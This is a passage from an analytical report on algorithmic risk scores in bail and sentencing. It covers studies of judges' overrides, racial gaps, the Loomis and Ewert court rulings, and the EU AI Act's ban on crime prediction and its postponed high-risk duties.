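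Ho also concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. When the tool and the judge agreed on an alternative to incarceration, about 14 percent of people reoffended, compared with 25.7 percent when the judge rejected the recommendation and chose incarceration. These figures alone do not establish that conclusion, because they do not separate any effect of jail from the judge's choice of whom to jail. The judge may have jailed people who seemed more dangerous for reasons the tool did not record, and those people might have reoffended more often whatever the sentence.

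Stevenson and Doleac simulated the same policy and estimated that if judges had always followed the recommendations, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Their simulation assumes that the people judges jailed were no riskier than released people with the same score. If judges were jailing the riskier ones, reoffending would have risen more.

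Neither study describes a uniform practice. *Judging Risk* reports that Virginia judges varied greatly in how they used the tool, and that a survey found them divided about whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing.

### A trial with randomly assigned scores

A randomized trial avoids most of these problems, because chance determines which cases come with a score. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the first one in a real court and reported it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). They tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system that uses nine factors to predict missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. Judges, who received the PSA in only some cases, could release a defendant on a signature alone or require a small or large cash bond.

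On average, giving judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had little effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterward. Violent offenses may have risen slightly among women.

Scores can be useful even when their average effect is small. Suppose a judge without scores demands cash bail from 30 of 100 low-risk defendants and 30 of 100 high-risk ones. With scores, the judge demands it from 15 of the low-risk defendants and 45 of the high-risk ones. The total is 60 both times, so the average effect is zero, even though the judge now distinguishes much better between the groups. Imai and colleagues likewise say that averages cannot show whether the PSA helps judges make better decisions.

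Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time, but their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. The same held for men and women and across racial groups. The judges may already have agreed with the recommendations they followed.

The trial covered 1,891 cases, and the main outcomes occurred in close to 30 percent of them. If about half of the cases came with a score, the margin of error for the difference between cases with and without one would be roughly plus or minus 4 percentage points. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the scores could still improve outcomes by two or three points without the trial detecting it. The margins are wider for women or for a single racial group.

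A further analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and others (2025) compared the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations. The PSA would have made more mistakes than the judges did, and more of them would have been false positives, because it recommended cash bonds that turned out to be unnecessary. Judges in this court would have made harsher decisions if they had followed the PSA more closely.

Nobody has run a comparable trial with COMPAS. Weaker studies of various tools give a somewhat more positive result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that associated risk tools with lower odds of incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). An odds ratio of 0.63 would lower an incarceration rate of 50 percent to 39 percent, which is a substantial drop, although both reductions are described as small in the meta-analysis. More than half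 of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason to discount the findings than their size.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That is a fair summary of the averages, but it fits less well with Albright's result, which suggests that the effect depends on whether a court gives judges a number or an instruction, and on who takes the blame if a decision turns out badly.

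### When judges override the tool

Effects may be small partly because judges so often reject the recommendation. The Data Collaborative for Justice at John Jay College examined 251,917 arraignments in New York City from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool predicts only whether a defendant will return to court. Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* gives the results for unconditional release without bail:

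| | Tool recommended release | Judge granted release | Judge granted release when recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felonies | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felonies | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanors | 92% | 78% | 83% |

In nearly all the disagreements, the tool recommended release and the judge did not grant it. Of every 100 people charged with violent felonies, the tool recommended release for 79, and judges released about 24 of those. They released only one or two of the other 21.

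How often judges followed a release recommendation also varied by borough. In nonviolent felony cases, they did so 72 percent of the time in the Bronx and 58 percent in Brooklyn, but only 39 to 43 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Judges also seemed to count unstable housing and earlier warrants against defendants a second time, since the tool had already included them.

These figures show how often judges disagreed with the tool. They do not show how judges would have decided without it, or that the judges were wrong to disagree. A judge may hold a man accused of a shooting for fear that he will hurt someone else, whereas the tool predicts only whether he will return to court.

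*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, examines outcomes for defendants whose judges follow the recommendations more often. When the tool recommended release, 15 percent of judges agreed less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent agreed more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who often departed from the tool gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. Judges' age, previous occupation and district explained some of the variation in how often they agreed, but half of it remained unexplained.

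Judges who often followed the tool released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed it less often, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the stricter judges could release more people without endangering the public.

That conclusion is reasonable if the two groups of judges had similar cases. But it is about release, and only indirectly about the tool, because a lenient judge who never opens the risk report will still "follow" most recommendations to release. The study supports releasing more of the people a tool rates as low risk, but it provides less evidence about whether judges would release more of them if asked to pay closer attention to the tool.

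It is hard to tell whether a particular override was a mistake. If a judge jails a man whom the tool would have released, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. Economists estimate this for groups of defendants by comparing judges who are randomly assigned similar cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, of whom 16 are arrested again, and a strict judge releases 60 of 100, of whom 8 are. If the strict judge would have released nobody whom the lenient one held, then the extra 20 people account for the extra 8 arrests. The estimated rearrest rate for defendants whom the strict judge would jail and the lenient judge would release is therefore 40 percent.

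*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) developed methods for evaluating judges' overrides of an algorithm in bail decisions. It found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

The better judges seem to have used facts the algorithm lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a poor predictor of whether someone will miss court or commit a crime. The study covered only 62 judges, so these patterns are tentative.

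Judges without any tool make similar mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and others compared bail decisions with a machine-learning model. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent, and they paid too much attention to the current charge. In a simulation, the model cut failures to appear and other pretrial misconduct by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9 percent with no more misconduct. These gains assume that the court follows the model's recommendations, and no court that leaves the decision to judges has come close to them.

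### What judges say about the scores

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, each with a different risk tool, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. The 27 were 44 percent of all the judges who handled pretrial hearings there. The hearings most often lasted about five minutes, and some judges first saw a file as the clerk called the case. (The names below are pseudonyms.)

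Judge Brown said he liked to find out why a score was high before deciding whether he agreed with it, but went straight to the number when he was in a hurry. Judge Williams found very high and very low scores most useful, because a middling score only matched what she would have expected anyway.

Judges readily set a score aside when it clashed with their view of the charge. Judge Garcia dismissed the high score of a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack because the score was based on a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched her detain a man with a low score because he had used a high-capacity gun magazine. She may have been right in both cases, but she was using the charge to decide when to trust the score, and Kleinberg and others had found that judges already rely too heavily on the charge.

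Judges also used scores to defend decisions they had made for other reasons. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited the score when a victim wanted someone locked up and he did not. Several judges feared the news coverage if a person they released hurt someone, and those in one county spoke of a rule about staying out of the local newspaper. A low score can protect a judge who releases someone, as Albright's theory predicts, but a judge who ignores it and orders detention runs little risk, because nobody holds judges to account for jailing a person who would have done no harm.

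Esthappan emphasizes that judges used scores to justify punitive decisions. Judge Hall's example shows that judges also used scores to justify leniency, and 27 interviews cannot establish which is more common. The interviews do help explain why the average effect of scores might be close to zero. If judges cite the score when it supports their decision and say "despite the risk score" when it does not, the score will come up in many hearings but rarely change the result.

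Judges' accounts of their own decisions can also differ from court records. Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey in which 79 percent of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with the tool's recommendation. New York judges followed release recommendations for violent felonies 30 percent of the time. The tools and courts were different, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on surveys alone.

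In laboratory experiments, researchers can show people the same case with and without a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment in which participants changed their prediction in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another 2019 experiment, people who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The experiments show that people give a score limited weight even when they have only accuracy to consider, and not victims, voters or crowded jails. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also find little sign that judges show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without question, which critics of risk tools often fear.

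### Why the studies disagree about race

The findings on racial gaps are harder to reconcile than those on average effects:

| Setting | Tool | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Broward sentences (Bahl and colleagues) | COMPAS | The gap in confinement grew after the county adopted the tool |
| Virginia sentences (Ho) | State sentencing tool | Among similar low-risk people, Black defendants got recommended alternatives 6 percent less often and served about a month longer |
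| Kentucky bail (Albright) | State pretrial tool | Judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants with the same score |
| New York violent felonies (John Jay College) | City pretrial tool | Where the tool recommended release, judges apparently granted it to 26 percent of Black, 32 percent of Hispanic and 43 percent of white defendants |
| Pretrial detention (Anwar and colleagues) | Pretrial tool | The gap was smaller among judges who followed recommendations more often |
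| Randomized trial (Imai and colleagues) | PSA | No significant effect on judges' error rates in any racial group |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 2024 review of 21 articles. It found little evidence that risk tools affect racial groups differently, but it also found few good studies.

Some of these findings only seem to conflict, because the studies addressed different questions. Bahl and colleagues examined whether a gap grew when a tool was introduced. The randomized trial tested nearly the same thing with a better method, but for a different tool. The Virginia, Kentucky and New York findings concern who benefits when judges see a recommendation. Albright compared people with the same score, so the gap in Kentucky must come from something else, which could be prejudice or facts about the case that judges saw and the formula left out. The New York figures are less precise. Davis Vanguard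 gives them as rates for violent felony cases in general, but judges granted release in only 25 percent of those cases, which is lower than the rate for any of the three groups. The figures make sense only for cases where the tool recommended release, and even those cases may differ in seriousness.

In the same county, judges can treat Black defendants more harshly than the tool recommends while the tool itself widens the racial gap. If a court told its judges to stop overriding the tool, it would remove that harsher treatment but not the tool's own effect on the gap.

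If judges followed a risk tool exactly, the remaining racial gap in release rates would depend on the tool. If New York judges had released exactly the people their tool recommended for release, across all types of charge, they would have released 87 percent of Black defendants and 85 percent of white defendants. If Broward judges had released exactly the people COMPAS rated low risk in ProPublica's file, they would have released 41 percent of Black defendants and 65 percent of white defendants.

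## What courts and legislators allow

The main American ruling on how judges may use COMPAS scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which came seven weeks after ProPublica's article. All seven justices agreed that judges may consider the score at sentencing, but they attached conditions, some of which are hard to follow.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offenses. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the rest but had them "read in," which allowed the judge to consider them at sentencing.

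COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales: pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The presentence report gave the judge these scores, along with a warning from the corrections department against using them to decide whether to incarcerate a person or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk tools, and told him "you're extremely high risk to re-offend." Loomis got eleven years out of a possible seventeen and a half, with six in prison and five under supervision.

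Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a judge reading a COMPAS chart does not know whether the comparison group comes from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge replied that he had used the scores only to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

### The secret formula

Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He argued in part that a defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the score because its weights were a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence based partly on a report that the defense had not seen.

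The Wisconsin court thought the comparison was imperfect because Loomis had the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 arrests. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts made the score misleading.

This addresses only one way a score can be wrong. Loomis could check that police had arrested him 12 times, but not whether COMPAS gave those arrests a sensible weight. The judge in *Gardner* had information that the defendant lacked, whereas nobody in the courtroom in Loomis's case knew how the formula worked. Neither side therefore had an advantage, but that did not show that the score was accurate.

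The justices did not know how COMPAS works either. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked the lawyers and had received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool, but the court refused it. She called the refusal a mistake because the court "needed all the help it could get."

Research on the tool's accuracy was mixed. A New York study found it satisfactory. In 2007, reviewers in California could not recommend it for use on individuals. A 2010 study there found that the general scale met the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed its own study. The justices said they were in no position to judge the science and left trial judges to decide how much weight to give a score.

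### The use of sex

Loomis also objected that COMPAS takes sex into account, though the parties disagreed about how. Loomis thought it might count being male as a risk factor, while the State said everyone gets the same assessment and the software then compares each person with a norm group of the same sex. The court held that using sex makes the scores more accurate, which benefits defendants too, and that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on his sex.

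If the State's account is right, the argument from accuracy is weak. A raw score higher than 75 percent of men's scores and 85 percent of women's would give a man an 8 and a woman a 9, although women reoffend less often on average. If women tend to have lower raw scores, separate norm groups raise women's deciles and lower men's, which would have helped Loomis.

The Wisconsin court did not decide whether an equal protection claim would succeed, because Loomis had not made one. He did cite *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 equal protection case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, even though the state had statistics to support the law.

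### One factor among several

Loomis's remaining argument was that he had a right to a sentence based on his own character and conduct, but COMPAS describes groups. The court took this seriously, quoting the statement in Northpointe's 2015 guide that risk assessment "is not about prediction at the individual level." It also noted the corrections department's warning that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if he has never committed a violent offense.

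The justices concluded that a sentence determined by COMPAS might violate due process, but that the score can help a judge who weighs it with other factors by giving her more complete information. They expected judges to disregard a score that does not fit the defendant, as corrections staff do in about 10 percent of cases.

This conclusion is reasonable, but a group rate still describes a group when a judge combines it with other evidence. A better reason to limit the COMPAS score is that the judge knows facts about the defendant that were not used to calculate it.

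The other factors also have to be separate from the score. The judge in Loomis's case said that COMPAS "reinforced" what he had concluded from the crime and from Loomis's history, but criminal history is a large part of what COMPAS measures. Suppose half of all defendants reoffend, a long record doubles the odds, and a tool uses only the record. A judge should put the risk of a man with a long record at 67 percent. If she treats his high score as independent confirmation and doubles the odds again, she gets 80 percent. COMPAS also uses other answers, but a judge cannot tell how much of a score just repeats the record.

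The court also did not make clear what it meant by forbidding judges to treat the score as "determinative." A score is useful to a judge only if it sometimes changes her decision, and if she gives it any weight, it will decide some close cases. In practice, the court requires her to name other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed." Wisconsin judges have so much discretion that this is easy to do. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

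Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in another separate opinion. She wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and quoted dictionary definitions of both words. This distinction does not help in close cases, where considering the score changes the defendant's sentence.

The court's list of permitted and forbidden uses has a similar problem:

| A judge may use the score to | A judge may not use the score to |
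|---|---|
| Divert a low-risk person from prison to an alternative | Decide whether to incarcerate someone |
| Help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision | Settle that question by itself |
| Set the conditions of probation and supervision | Decide how severe a sentence should be |

Suppose two men face prison for the same crime, and the judge diverts the one who scored 2 but not the one who scored 9. The first row of the left column allows this use of the score, yet the score also determines which man goes to prison. Even if the second man lost nothing because he was going to prison anyway, Loomis's judge cited the scores in ruling out probation, and for a defendant in his position, losing probation means going to prison.

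### Whether a written warning is enough

Under the ruling, every presentence report with a COMPAS score must list the limits on its use, and should also warn the judge that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and determines the scores;
- the scores come from group data and can identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk;
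- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- the developers intended COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court wanted officials to update the list as new research appeared.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. After reading the one about minority offenders, for example, she would not know whether to treat a Black defendant's 8 as a 7. In Broward County, that adjustment would probably have made her estimate worse, because Black and white defendants in the same score band reoffended at similar rates. It would be more useful to tell her how many of every 100 Wisconsin men with that score committed a new offense within two years, but Wisconsin had no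 validation study to provide the figure. Idaho was closer to this in 2016. When its courts ordered a presentence report for certain offenders, the report had to include current reoffending rates for people at low, moderate and high risk.

Loomis's case is evidence against relying on warnings. His judge had the corrections department's warning in the presentence report and still cited the scores when he ruled out probation. Most of the warnings the justices later required did not yet exist. The justices still upheld the sentence because the judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS. Any judge can say this, and even a sincere judge may be mistaken about her own reasons.

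In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, seeing actual outcomes helped participants much more than reminders of the base rate did. This suggests that regular reports to judges on what happened to the people they sentenced might help more than a paragraph of cautions.

Abrahamson would have gone further than her colleagues by requiring each judge to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. An appeal court would then have some reasoning to review. But for that discussion, judges would need information about COMPAS that the Supreme Court had been unable to get.

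*Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, by equivant, presents the ruling as confirmation that the state can keep using COMPAS to aid judges, while Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argues that the court failed to protect defendants' due process rights. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, so the decision binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### The Canadian prison service's burden of proof

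The Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar gap in the evidence in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) but reached a different result. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, objected that the federal prison service used psychological and statistical tools to make decisions about him that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous people. Two of these tools were the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Static-99, the main tools in the dispute over margins of error for individuals.

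According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, Canada's prison service had told Ewert that it would review its tools. In 2007 a judge and an appeal court both dismissed his case because of the promised review, but the service never finished the research it had promised in 2005. The Supreme Court found that developers had built and tested the tools on "predominantly non-Indigenous populations," and that by continuing to use them the service had failed in its duty to ensure its information about prisoners was accurate. According to the court's plain-language summary, prison authorities must show that such tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners.

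Ewert won under the statute that governs Canadian prisons and lost his constitutional claims, so the legal question was not the same as in Wisconsin. In practice, the cases differ in who has to produce the evidence. Loomis had to show by clear and convincing evidence that his judge had relied on something improper, and the court added the lack of a Wisconsin validation study to a list of warnings. The Canadian court treated the lack of a study as the prison service's failure. The Canadian rule seems better because an agency has the records and money to test its tools and a prisoner does not.

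A duty to validate risk scores may be hard to meet for small groups. Researchers might have to follow about 380 Indigenous men in one score band to estimate their reoffending rate within 5 percentage points, and a small prison population may not include that many. The ruling also does not settle which kind of accuracy counts, which Northpointe and ProPublica had disagreed about.

### American statutes

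By the time of Loomis's appeal, several American states had written risk tools into their sentencing laws. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that Kentucky required judges to consider the results and that Ohio required its corrections department to choose a single validated tool. Indiana's highest court had encouraged judges to use such tools to decide how a person should serve a sentence, but not to decide its overall length.

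Later laws dealt more directly with secrecy and validation. In 2019 Idaho opened the data and records behind pretrial risk tools to public inspection, gave defendants the right to see the calculations behind their own scores, and barred developers from using trade secrecy to withhold this information in a criminal case. A California law passed the same year requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the results.

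Idaho's law addresses Rudin and colleagues' complaint about errors nobody can check. But both laws apply only to pretrial tools, so a defendant like Loomis, who challenged a score used at sentencing, could not have relied on either.

### The European ban and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of these laws by banning some predictions of crime. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits selling or using an AI system to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling that person or assessing his personality.

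The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that the EU AI Act's article on crime prediction does not outlaw the practice in general, and that it takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. That definition covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, so a score computed from a criminal record is arguably profiling. But the Act also lists tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" through profiling as "high-risk" systems, which are lawful if they meet certain requirements. Legislators evidently expected some of these tools to remain in use.

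Most cases will therefore depend on the word "solely." A program that picked out likely burglars by age, address and debts alone would fall under the ban. A prison tool that uses past crimes and conduct in custody, and whose results staff review, is more likely to count as high-risk. Catalonia's RisCanvi seems to be such a tool.

It is less clear whether the ban covers COMPAS, which uses criminal history but can still give a high violence score to a young unemployed man who has never been violent. If an assessment is no longer "solely" automated once a judge has read the case file, the ban will cover almost no court tools. That reasoning would be much like the Wisconsin court's. A fixed formula might also fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system, in which case neither the ban nor the duties would apply.

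The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban, but they do not bind courts. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, emphasizes that each system needs its own assessment. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

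The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable and representative data, keep technical records, and design for accuracy and human oversight. The data requirement resembles the Canadian rule, since a tool tested only on the majority population might not satisfy it. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation, which Loomis never got, of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them.

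None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The ban |
| August 2, 2025 | Enforcement of the ban |
| August 2, 2026 | High-risk duties, under the original Act |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties, under the amended Act |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. In it, legislators blamed the change on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the uses affected. Systems already on the market may qualify for a further grace period. About a year after the ban on prohibited practices took effect, the Future of Privacy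 Forum reported that no regulator had announced any action under it.

Under strict conditions, the amendment also lets agencies that use a high-risk tool, not just the companies that supply it, process sensitive data such as race to look for bias. ProPublica could compare Black and white defendants only because Florida's records stated their race. A European agency would need such data to run the same check.

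### What governments are using now

Hundreds of jurisdictions still use COMPAS, according to Severson, but much of the new activity involves tools for managing people already in prison, where the law is more permissive. Loomis challenged only the use of risk scores at sentencing, and the Wisconsin court said that the due process protections for sentencing may not apply to many routine corrections decisions.

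In Michigan, for example, Cartwright reports that the corrections department planned to begin testing a new classification system at selected men's prisons on December 1, 2026. The state holds about 32,000 people, and their security levels determine how freely they can move and which classes and activities they can join. The new system will analyze data continuously instead of waiting for scheduled reviews. Officials expect its predictions of violence to be about 30 percent more accurate, but they did not explain in their announcement how they calculated that figure.

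The 30 percent figure could describe a large or a small improvement. If the current system has an AUC of 0.60, a 30 percent increase in the AUC itself would bring it to 0.78 (0.60 × 1.3), which would be unusually good for a tool of this kind. If the department instead measured the gain over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, the new AUC would be only 0.63 (0.5 + 0.10 × 1.3), and staff would hardly notice the difference.

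The announcement also leaves out what information the system uses, whether staff can override it, and how the department will check for bias. It does not describe the classification tool as AI, although Recidiviz, which helped develop the tool, says its own wider platform uses AI. The pilot covers only men's prisons, so it cannot show whether the system works for women.

England and Wales use AI in their new early release scheme, but apparently not to predict who is safe to release. Since October 1, 2026, the scheme has let eligible prisoners leave after a third of their sentence instead of 40 or 50 percent. Xinhua's *Early release of prisoners begins in England, Wales under new scheme* (2026) reports that prisons were 98 percent full, that about 700 people left on the first day, and that the government expects to release about 4,500 by June 2027.

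The UK government's *Prisons and probation* describes AI tools that extract information from emailed court warrants so that the information reaches the right prison, and other software that links prisoners' records and calculates release dates. This work is more clerical than that implied by The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026), whose headline might suggest that software was choosing whom to free. The UK government has announced £10 million for AI tools as part of an effort to stop prisons from freeing people by mistake. A wrong release date can do serious harm, but staff can check it against the warrant on the day, which nobody can do with a forecast of reoffending.

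The same ministry does use AI for prediction elsewhere. In a press release, the UK government describes a "violence predictor" that considers factors such as a prisoner's age and past violence in custody, so that officers can step in or move people before a fight starts. The ministry is also exploring analytics and AI to help youth justice caseworkers see where early support might benefit a child.
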